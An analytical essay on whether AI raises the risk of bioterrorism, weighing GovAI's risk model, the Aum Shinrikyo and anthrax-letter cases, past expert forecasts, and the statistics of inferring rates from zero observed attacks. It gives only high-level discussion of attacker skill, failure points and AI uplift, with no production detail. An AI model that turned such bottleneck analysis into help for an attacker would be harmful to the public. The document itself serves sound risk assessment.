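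In a report for GovAI, Luca Righetti estimates the risk of such an attack from how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, and how often an attempt would succeed. Without help from AI, he puts the chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people at 0.15% a year, or about once in 670 years. His 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, and the median estimate among 11 outside reviewers was 0.1%. No such attack has ever happened, so these figures rest on judgement about each step, and the historical record can do little to check them.

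### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, probably made the most serious attempt by any group outside government to build weapons of this kind. The journalist Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in September 2026, says the cult had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited among Japan's brightest graduates. GovAI cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult wanted biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction.

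Aum began working on biological weapons in about 1990, five years before the attack that made it famous. In 1993 its members released anthrax bacteria in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, hoping to start an outbreak. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. *Anthrax revisited* explains that this attempt and several others failed because the cult used a weakened strain meant for vaccinating animals.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in chemistry, and in June 1994 the cult killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with sarin, a nerve agent it had made. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The leaders had ordered the attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and the sarin was of poor quality. Thirteen people died and thousands sought treatment.

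Bergen concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and a great deal of money could not build true weapons of mass destruction. That is fair if the standard is what Aum wanted, but Tokyo was a mass-casualty attack in the ordinary sense and belongs in the base rate. The anthrax failure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it came from a mistake about biology that more money wouldn't have fixed but a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. This account may be incomplete, since Japanese investigators uncovered only a small part of the programme, according to *Anthrax revisited*.

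### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, letters containing anthrax spores began to reach American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", and they convinced many people in Washington that foreign terrorists had acquired biological weapons.

The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's biological defence programme, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, the attack needed none of Aum's years of secret preparation, because Ivins had spent his career working with anthrax and had access to a secure laboratory.

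The death toll was low partly because anthrax doesn't normally pass from one person to another. The sender also may not have wanted to kill many people. *Going Viral* says at least part of the aim was to exploit people's fear of disease, and one letter told its reader to take penicillin. The case therefore doesn't show how many people a skilled insider could have killed if they had tried. It also provides little evidence about outsiders, who are the main worry with AI.

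### Earlier warnings

Government officials warned of attacks like these before AI developers did. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The fear had some basis, since the CIA had learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sketched a bomb for him. But it also helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003, in search of weapons that Saddam Hussein did not have. Officials mostly gave no probabilities, so we can say only that the large attacks they feared did not happen.

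Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked experts on security and weapons proliferation to estimate the probability of attacks. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of 85 of them. For a "major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years, the median answer was 20% and the average 32.6%. For a chemical attack of the same kind, the median was 15% and the average 30.5%. Lugar put the combined risk of an attack with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

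Almost two decades later, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reported that none of these attacks had occurred. That is right for biology, but for chemistry it depends on how strictly one reads the question. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq carried out 15 attacks with chlorine, which according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* killed 115 people and injured more than 850. Bergen quotes Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, as saying that the explosions, not the chlorine, caused the deaths. On a lenient reading, the chemical forecast still came true within two years.

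The experts' average forecast of 32.6% for a biological attack within ten years left a 67% chance of no attack, so the group as a whole should have expected none. If the same risk had continued for a second decade, the chance of 20 years without an attack would still have been about 45%. Booker and colleagues think the experts predicted poorly and point out that hardly any of them answered at or near zero, but zero wasn't necessarily the right answer. The outcome is strong evidence against the forecasts of the four people who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more.

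Two patterns in the survey's answers are better reasons to distrust it than the way things turned out. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five years and ten, which makes sense only if the danger almost disappeared after 2010. Booker and colleagues also found far more answers between 50% and 59% than in the ranges on either side, and suspect that many people had written exactly 50%. People often give that number when they have no idea, and it pulls the average up.

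Even the headline figures of 50% and 70% are questionable. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them from the averages or medians. Combining the four medians as though the risks were independent gives close results, 48% and 67%, but Lugar warned against that calculation and wrote that the survey was not a scientific poll. Most documents that cite the survey omit his warning.

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). No attack on the scale the commission had in mind followed. But the forecast set no minimum number of casualties, so anyone who counts every small attack with a toxic chemical could say it came true.

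The commission also made its forecast conditional on the world failing to act "decisively and with great urgency". This makes the forecast hard to score, because its defenders can always say that the world did act. But in January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By the commissioners' own grading, the condition still held, so the forecast should count as a miss.

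The astronomer Martin Rees made a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side. Rees stated no probability, but few people offer an even bet on something they think unlikely. No bioterrorist attack caused that many casualties. A laboratory accident would also have counted, so the outcome of the bet depends on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. If it did, Rees was right for a reason unrelated to terrorism.

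Prevention may have made the warnings look wrong, but its known successes mostly stopped attacks that would have killed few people by poison. American forces killed or captured many of the men behind the chlorine bombs in Iraq, but the chlorine had added little to the bombs. In 2018 German police arrested an Islamic State supporter in Cologne who was making ricin, which has almost always failed as a terrorist weapon. Thirteen years after September 11, according to Tin and colleagues, the US budget for biological defence was nearly 11 times what it had been at the time of the anthrax letters. Nobody can observe whether that spending also deterred somebody more capable.

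Overestimation probably played a larger part. The main evidence is the commission's failed forecast and the careless arithmetic in the Lugar answers. The absence of a large biological attack is weaker evidence, because an event given a 20% or 30% chance will usually not happen even if the forecast is sound. Showing a bias would take dozens of such forecasts, and only a few exist.

Bergen, who is scathing about the fears of 2001 to 2003, takes today's warnings more seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians. This is a weak reason, because the people who answered Lugar's questions were mostly specialists too, and they still gave the same figure for five years as for ten. A better reason would be that today's warnings rest partly on measurements of what AI models can do, which had no equivalent in 2005.

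### How wide is the uncertainty?

If a mass-casualty attack is one that kills or injures at least 100 people, the record contains one biological case in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. Assuming such attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.0005 to 0.11 a year, or from about one attack every 2,000 years to one every nine years.

The real uncertainty is wider than the calculated interval, because the calculation assumes that the one case, the Rajneeshee food poisoning, is representative of the attacks people fear. The Rajneeshees were only trying to keep voters at home during a local election. Adding the large chemical attacks would narrow the calculated interval, but it would mean averaging a food poisoning with nerve gas on a subway and truck bombs in a civil war, none of which is much like an engineered epidemic.

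A model first outscored most virologists in spring 2025. For the 20 months from then to December 2026, the interval for the yearly rate gives an *expected count* (that rate times the number of years) of 0.0008 to 0.19 attacks. Even at the top of that range, there would have been an 83% chance of no biological mass-casualty attack if AI had made no difference.

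## Why are there so few attackers, and would AI change that?

To start an epidemic on purpose, a person or small group has to be able to make a dangerous virus, want to kill a great many people, keep working for months and avoid police attention. Few people meet any one of these conditions, let alone all of them. AI might give many more people the skill, but how much that would raise the number of attacks depends on how many of them also meet the other conditions.

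Luca Righetti's model for GovAI, which produced the estimate of 0.15% a year without help from AI, assigns a number to each condition. It covers attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting for no state or organisation, uses a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, state programmes, anthrax and chemical weapons, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

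### Six factors multiplied together

The model multiplies the number of people who could afford to try (A) by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory (L), the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles (O), the yearly rate at which people set out to do it (R), the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (E) and the average death toll (D). The result is deaths per year. The table uses GovAI's middle values for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. The fourth and last rows are products of the others.

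| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: would also get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do it (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| R: people who try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
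| E: release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The figures for A are among the firmest because they start from American degree statistics. The United States awards about 10,000 doctorates in biology a year, and Righetti judges that about 3,000 of them involve the relevant laboratory work. The estimate then allows for skills that fade, excludes people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the whole world. The 90% range for biology PhDs still runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

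Experts disagree much more about L. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a chance of 0–5% and highly skilled people 55–75%.

The figures for L are lower than the figure for PhDs partly because most people give up. Righetti estimates that about a third of those who put in one month of work would still be going after three months, and 8% after a year. This estimate is based on bomb plots and the preparations of lone attackers, with how long people keep up diets and gym memberships as a rough check. In a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after twelve.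 On these figures, 63% of the successes would come from the few who last at least a year. AI would make a large difference only if it helped people who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

For O, which covers things like getting materials and avoiding detection, GovAI draws on comparisons as distant as elaborate heists, of which only five in a sample of 23 failed. Lone attackers do worse. One study found that 26% of them had revealed specific plans to somebody. Righetti raises the estimate for O for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, since they are probably more competent than most would-be attackers. The report gives inconsistent results, with 50% for the relevant population in its text, 33% for people without a biology PhD in its summary table, and 26% in its detailed tables. The results tables also label this row as the share who would be caught or stopped,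 but the results make sense only if it is the share who succeed.

E is roughly the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that at least one known virus would serve the purpose, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that does, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. That comes to 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. The average death toll of 2.5 million comes from the record of natural epidemics.

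### The number nobody can measure

Intent, the R in the model, is the chance that a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to make such a virus. Righetti estimates from terrorism databases that there is about one case per 100 million science graduates per year. Righetti also compares this rate with the rates of other rare violence, including murder-suicides by airline pilots, mass shootings and plots to assassinate American presidents, and assumes that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as the plots against presidents.

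GovAI's main text appears to get that comparison wrong. It gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But 32 plots since the Second World War, among an average of 175 million American adults, is about one plot per 400 million person-years, which is the rate given in the report's appendix. That is about 0.0025 per million, 30 to 40 times lower than the figure in the main text.

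This matters because the model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the database figure of 0.01 and the mistaken 0.1. The appendix's overall estimate is much lower, at one person in a billion per year, with a range from one in five billion to one in 50 million. The model's rate is 30 times that central estimate and above the range.

The records may also miss many attempts. Public sources show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin there. Intent also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A first successful attack with a virus might inspire imitators, and we could not predict that from an average over quiet decades.

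If the model's rates hold for people who would fail as well as for those who would succeed, it implies that two or three people worldwide make a serious attempt each year, and that only about one in 300 of them releases a working virus. But a researcher who went through public case histories for Righetti found only about two comparable cases in several decades. Either nearly all attempts stay hidden or the model's rates are too high, and the assassination error makes the second explanation more likely.

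### What the model predicts with AI

The last row of the table gives a chance of 0.16% a year, close to GovAI's published 0.15%. A small difference is expected because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with values drawn from each factor's range, and the median result needn't equal the product of the factors' middle values. The death estimates differ more. A 0.16% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the published 2,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, which the worst epidemics pull up, while the published figure is the median of the simulations. If so, the published figure understates the expected deaths.

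The AI scenario assumes that models have passed two thresholds and that developers have added no safeguards. Models pass the first threshold if a randomized trial shows that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. They pass the second if they help science graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at seven out of nine. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about half that.

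Righetti then raises L from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs, from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The published estimate of the chance of an epidemic rises to 1.05% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%. Multiplying the middle values gives 1.1%. If AI could also help find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, the estimated chance would rise to 1.3% a year, and estimated deaths would rise much more steeply, to 52,000 a year.

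The scenario is hypothetical, and the Active Site trial found no such gain. In a footnote, Righetti also doubles R for everyone without a biology PhD, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that doubling, the same growth in skill produces a risk of only about 0.7% a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their combined median estimate rose from 0.1% a year without AI to 0.6% with it, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the AI scenario. The median for the six experts alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000. GovAI's own estimate was a much larger increase, from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer didn't expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems. Another considered raising the figures for intent in the AI scenario but decided this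 would be too speculative.

The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The larger survey is a better check, because its participants hadn't seen the model. Its closest comparable answers went from 0.3% to about 2%, but Righetti suspects that they also cover laboratory accidents. The reviewers also disagreed more than their averages suggest. For several factors, some gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap, so at least one range in each such pair must miss the true value.

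### Thousands of biologists, hardly any attacks

One argument is that a lack of skill can't be what keeps attacks rare. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Far more people have advanced training now than in 2001, but the anthrax letters of that year are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. If a lack of skill were holding attackers back, attacks should have increased as more people were trained. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks attacks are rare because "most people don't want to do terrorism".

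Manheim is surely right about most people, but the argument relies on too high an estimate of how many of those PhDs could start an epidemic. By GovAI's figures, only about 20,000 people with biology PhDs worldwide could do it alone. If that number had been the same for the past 25 years, the total would be 500,000 person-years. If one in a million of these people had tried each year, more than three times the rate in the model, we would expect 0.5 releases over the whole period. The absence of any release is therefore unsurprising even at that rate. But in the AI scenario, more than a million people would be capable, and the same rate would produce about one release a year.

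The argument is stronger if the work is easier than Righetti thinks. If nearly all of the 150,000 could do it, the same 25 years would include about 3.75 million person-years, and a rate of one release per million person-years would predict about four releases. The absence of any would then be decent evidence that intent is rarer than that. If making a virus is hard even for a trained biologist, the record offers little reassurance.

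We can also test the argument by looking at the people who did try. Righetti cites a database with 48 cases since the early 1990s in which individuals tried to obtain a biological agent. That small number supports the claim that intent is scarce. But only ten of the 48 succeeded, and most wanted toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Successes are also easier to find out about than failures, so the real success rate was probably lower. Good police work may explain some of the failures, but this record and Aum's wasted years on anthrax suggest that lack of skill was at least sometimes a problem.

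Both seem to be scarce. Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been too few biological attacks to say whether knowledge or something else is preventing them. If the number of attacks is a product of several small numbers, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so asking which one is the bottleneck is a little misleading. It matters more which of these numbers AI can raise, and by how much.

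### Giving skill to people who have the intent

Dario Amodei explains the rarity of attacks differently. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the skill and the wish to kill millions rarely occur in the same person. He therefore worries that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people the skill they lack. If he is right, the good record of biologists is no reassurance, because the new danger would come from people without their training.

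The claim that skill and intent rarely coincide is plausible, but it has important exceptions. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters came from someone with both. Aum Shinrikyo recruited graduates. Axios quotes Amodei himself as writing that many terrorists seem to be at least relatively well educated, though few educated terrorists are virologists.

GovAI's model assumes almost the opposite of what Amodei assumes. In the model, people with biology PhDs are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else. Righetti reasons that biologists are more aware of the option, and that people are more willing to attempt something when they have a real chance of success. Because of this assumption, people with biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the model's estimated risk without AI. Four reviewers argued that people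 with technical degrees are less likely to become radical, and two argued that they are more likely to. There are too few cases to settle the question.

Amodei's argument also requires enough people who want mass death and would choose a virus to cause it. Research on terrorism gives several reasons to doubt that there are. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it with much less trouble. In the literature that GovAI reviews, lone attackers typically choose simpler plots. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as chemicals and anthrax, probably in part because a contagious disease would also kill their own side. Al-Qaeda's leaders even hesitated over the September 11 plan because of its scale and complexity.

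Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, draw on political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. Guns and home-made bombs fit this description well, but an engineered virus fits it badly. AI would mainly make the virus easier to produce, and Olvera's interviewees noted that it does the same for bombs.

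Practice matters even with familiar weapons. Islamic State spent years improving its car bombs in Iraq and Syria by trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the engineers who knew how to build them were dead. Broekaert and Clarke use this to show how a group loses know-how that nobody has written down. It is also a reason to think, as Amodei supposes, that a lack of skill holds back people who already have strong intent. It doesn't show whether a chatbot could replace such engineers. When Islamic State's Afghan branch urged its supporters to use AI in 2025, its suggestions included at least one everyday use, which was coming up with ideas for a modest fashion business.

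A few people have wanted to kill without limit. One academic study collected 15 cases of people or groups who might welcome mass death, from apocalyptic believers to radical environmentalists. Righetti considers only about three close to the scenario: a senior scientist in Aum, a school shooter who wrote of hating humanity, and Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent mail bombs hoping to bring down industrial society. Experts told Righetti that Kaczynski might have tried to make a virus if he had had access to modern biology. He best fits Amodei's argument because he had intelligence, patience and murderous intent but no training in biology. Loners like him also have fewer friends and allies they would want to keep from harm.

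GovAI roughly estimates that 450,000 Americans hold beliefs that, in extreme form, could justify causing an epidemic. Applying the rates at which other extremists turn to violence gives a median of one attempt in the United States every ten years, and about one every hundred years by somebody with a science degree. The 90% range for all American attempts is from nearly two a year to one in almost 200 years. Righetti thinks these estimates are probably too low because they leave out people with no ideology.

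Those people may be the ones Amodei fears most. In the passages Axios quotes, he calls most individual attackers disturbed, and therefore unpredictable, and says the unskilled among them might gain the most from AI. Arguments about the rational choice of weapon don't apply very well to unpredictable people, but a project that takes months of careful work demands patience and self-control. People who give up after a few weeks would gain little from an AI model that only corrected their mistakes, but could gain a lot if it cut the work to a few weeks.

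AI could also create intent where there was none. Righetti gives the example of a person who wouldn't spend a year on a plan with a 1% chance of success but might spend three months on one with a 20% chance. Amodei raises the possibility that advances in biology will make more selective attacks possible, which would weaken one of the reasons militant groups have avoided using disease as a weapon. The Covid-19 pandemic is some evidence on the other side. It showed how much damage a virus can do, but according to research GovAI cites, it doesn't seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

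Amodei's remaining premise is that AI supplies the skill. The laboratory evidence for this is weak so far. Transformer reported in February 2026 that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts but tended to confuse novices. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about someone like a disgruntled virologist than about a beginner. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the premise may well be truer now. It is also the only premise in either argument that tests of AI models can check.

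### More skill, the same intent

The next table shows what happens in GovAI's model when AI raises skill by the full amount in the scenario but does not change intent. In every row, the number of capable people grows from about 124,000 to 1.13 million, and only the assumption about who wants to attack differs. The first row uses the model's own rates. In the second, biology PhDs are as unlikely to try as the general public, which is close to Amodei's view. The third uses the appendix's estimate of one in a billion for everybody.

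| Assumption about intent | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs most likely to try | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4 times |
| Biology PhDs no likelier than the public | 0.05% | 0.46% | 10 times |
| One person in a billion tries each year | 0.002% | 0.02% | 9 times |

With the model's own rates, a ninefold rise in the number of capable people raises the risk only about fourfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups with less intent to attack. If Amodei is right about biologists, today's risk is lower than GovAI thinks, but AI increases it by a larger factor. In the third row, even if AI had passed both thresholds, an epidemic of this kind would occur about once in 4,000 years.

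A test that found AI had raised the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11% would be correct in all three rows, although the risk with AI is 30 times higher in the first row than in the third. Better virology exams or bigger laboratory trials wouldn't narrow that gap, because they don't measure intent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. It proposes specifying six attributes before a test begins, including the attacker's knowledge, money and time. That would make it clearer what kind of attacker a test is about, but none of the six is motive, so a developer could fill in the whole profile and still not know whether any such person exists.

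Capability matters even when intent is rare. If AI enabled all 220 million people in the model to make the virus, and the practical obstacles stayed the same, the model's rates of intent would give an epidemic about every seven years. Even a rate of one in a billion would give one about every 90 years. GovAI also shows that capability and intent compound. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to about 10%, and below 33,000 if their intent rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

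In all three rows, such an epidemic was very unlikely in the 20 months since a model first outscored most virologists. Even in the first row, and even if AI had passed both thresholds on the first day, the chance of no such epidemic by December 2026 was about 99%. The absence of one therefore can't show whether the tests have measured skill correctly. It is stronger evidence against extreme estimates of how many people would attempt an attack. Two answers in the larger survey implied that one person in 1,000 would try in a given year. If that were true of just the 20,000 biology PhDs who could already succeed, there would be 20 releases and about four epidemics every year, with or without AI.

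## How much can a count of zero change a probability?

Two years without an attack would be very unlikely if such attacks happened four times a year on average, but not surprising if they happened once a century. The absence of attacks can therefore refute some claims about AI while barely changing the probability of others, and a short formula gives the size of the change for each claim. The formula assumes that an attack would follow soon after it became possible and that the public would hear of it. If attacks take a long time to prepare or go undetected, the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

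### The chance of a quiet period

Suppose attacks happen at a constant average rate of r per year, and one attack doesn't change the chance of another. If we divide each year into n short intervals, the chance of an attack in any one interval is about r/n, so the chance of no attack in it is about 1 − r/n. A period of T years contains nT intervals, so the chance of no attacks in the whole period is about (1 − r/n)^(nT). As n grows, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718.

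The product rT is the expected number of attacks in the period. If a claim implies an expected count of one, the chance of seeing none is still 37%. If it implies three, the chance is 5%.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of what happened under one claim divided by its probability under another. If the first claim implies a high attack rate r1 and the second a low rate r0, the ratio after T years without an attack is e^(−r1T) / e^(−r0T) = e^(−(r1−r0)T). By Bayes' rule, the new odds between the claims are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

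GovAI estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic at 0.15% without help from AI, and at 1.05% if AI has passed the thresholds in GovAI's report and nobody has added safeguards. At values this low, a yearly probability is nearly the same as a yearly rate, so the two rates differ by about 0.009, or 0.018 over two years. Two years without such an epidemic are therefore e^(−0.018), or 0.982, times as likely under the higher estimate as under the lower one. Someone who started at even odds between the two estimates should now be at 0.982 to 1, which lowers their confidence in the higher one from 50% to 49.55%.

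Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 256 years without an attack, because (r1 − r0)T has to reach ln 10, or about 2.3. With the medians from GovAI's reviewers, 0.6% and 0.1%, it would take about 460 years. Even two years overstates the attack-free period so far, since a model first outscored most virologists only 20 months ago.

The absence of AI-enabled attacks is stronger evidence for types of attack that are more common. The record before AI contains roughly one chemical attack per decade that killed or injured more than 100 people. If AI added one more per decade, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no AI-enabled attack of this kind in two years. If AI added none, that chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.82, which lowers a 50% probability that AI adds one attack per decade to 45%. If the claim is instead that AI adds one attack per year, the ratio after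 two years is 0.14, and a 50% probability falls to 12%.

The next table compares five claims about the rate of some kind of attack. Each claim starts with a probability of 20%. Equal starting probabilities are arbitrary, but they make it easy to see which claims become more or less likely.

| Claimed rate | Chance of two silent years | Confidence after two silent years | Confidence after 20 silent years |
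|---|---|---|---|
| Three a year | 0.2% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| One a year | 13.5% | 4.6% | Almost zero |
| One in ten years | 81.9% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| 1.05% a year | 97.9% | 33.4% | 42.3% |
| 0.15% a year | 99.7% | 34.0% | 50.6% |

Two years without an attack nearly rule out the two highest claimed rates, so anyone who took frequent attacks seriously should now be much less worried. The average of the five rates, weighted by confidence, drops from 0.82 attacks a year to 0.08. The evidence is strongest against the two survey answers that implied about four epidemics a year, because at that rate the chance of two years without one would be about 1 in 3,000. But the two years provide almost no help in choosing between the two lowest claims, 1.05% and 0.15%.

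Two years without an attack are only weak evidence against most of the rates in GovAI's 90% range for the AI scenario. The range goes up to 12.75% a year, and even at that rate there is a 76% chance of no attack in two years.

The table also depends on the assumption that attacks happen independently. If imitation made attacks come five at a time, an average of one attack a year would mean one wave every five years, and the chance of two years without an attack would be 67% instead of 13.5%. So if imitation is common, the table overstates how much the absence of attacks counts against the higher claimed rates.

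Other kinds of evidence can change a probability much more. The Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, and so about a 64% chance of missing it. If AI had no effect, the chance of finding no significant difference was about 95%, assuming the usual 5% threshold for significance. The ratio of those chances is 0.67, so finding no significant difference would lower a 50% prior probability that AI doubles the odds to 40%. The trial tested bench skills, while the absence of attacks concerns epidemics, so the two ratios don't measure the same thing. Still, a small and rather inconclusive trial provides much stronger evidence on its question than two years without an attack provide on whether the probability is 1.05% or 0.15%.

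### The rule of three

Doctors have the same problem when a treatment has had no recorded bad outcomes. J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand gave a simple formula in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. If a bad outcome has happened to none of n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the formula for groups of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

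The 3 comes from the formula for the chance of no events in T years, e^(−rT), where r is the yearly rate. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance is only 5%, and e^(−rT) equals 0.05 when rT is very close to 3. For events in time, the limit is therefore about 3/T per year. It doesn't require a minimum of 30 trials, because a year can be divided into as many intervals as we like.

Two years without an attack give an upper limit of 1.5 attacks a year, more than 140 times the rate of 1.05% a year in GovAI's AI scenario. Lowering the limit to that rate would take about 285 years without an attack. A longer record gives a lower limit. No biological attack killed 100 people between 1970 and 2019, so the limit for that period is 3/50 a year, or about one attack every 17 years. But those 50 years came before AI could help anyone carry out an attack, so they can't set a limit on today's rate,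 which AI may have raised.

It's easy to mistake an upper limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reuses an example from the 1983 article. A dye that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new dye to 167 patients, and none had the reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's risk. A sample this small doesn't show much by itself, so the higher figure doesn't mean the new dye is probably worse.

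Winkler and colleagues therefore start from what a doctor would already have believed. They set the average estimate for the new dye at the old dye's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average estimate falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. As in the table, the average falls so far because a small chance of a high risk had been pulling it up, and a clean record makes a high risk less likely.

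The result depends heavily on the starting belief, and no neutral one is available. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express no information. These usually give similar answers, but not when the count is zero. For the dye, the upper limit can lie anywhere from almost nothing to 1.8%, depending on the prior chosen. This is a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about AI from the absence of attacks alone. Two people can agree on the count and the arithmetic and still reach very different rates, because their answers depend almost entirely on their prior beliefs.

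Taking the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the rate of false alarms gives a probability below 2% that she had the disorder. Using the average estimate of that rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gives 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test therefore made the disorder seem less likely. Winkler and colleagues recommend that people candidly report the whole range of what they believe and apply any caution when making the decision.

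*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts combine several upper limits from the rule of three, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level they intended. Models of bioterrorism are especially prone to this because they multiply many uncertain factors. If every factor in GovAI's model were set to its upper limit, the product would be far above the value that the true figure has a 5% chance of exceeding. GovAI's simulations avoid this problem.

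### Two slogans about absent evidence

Neither of the two common slogans about missing evidence holds in every case. People who dismiss the lack of attacks tend to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a line that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used about the weapons nobody could find in Iraq. People who like Bayes' rule often say the opposite, that absence of evidence is evidence of absence.

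The philosopher Elliott Sober separates two questions that the first slogan conflates: whether an observation is evidence about a hypothesis at all, and how strong that evidence is. An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of those probabilities, called likelihoods, measures how strongly. Sober's main example is the search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one supports the idea that the species share an ancestor, while failing to find one usually counts only slightly against it, because so few animals leave fossils that the search was likely to fail either way.

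A theorem of probability explains why the failed search must count for something. Confidence in a claim today has to equal the average of what it would be after an attack and what it would be after silence, each weighted by its chance:

P(claim) = P(claim | attack) × P(attack) + P(claim | silence) × P(silence)

Today's confidence in a claim is the average of what it would be after an attack and after no attack, weighted by the probability of each. So if an attack would raise confidence, the absence of one must lower it, unless one of the two outcomes was impossible.

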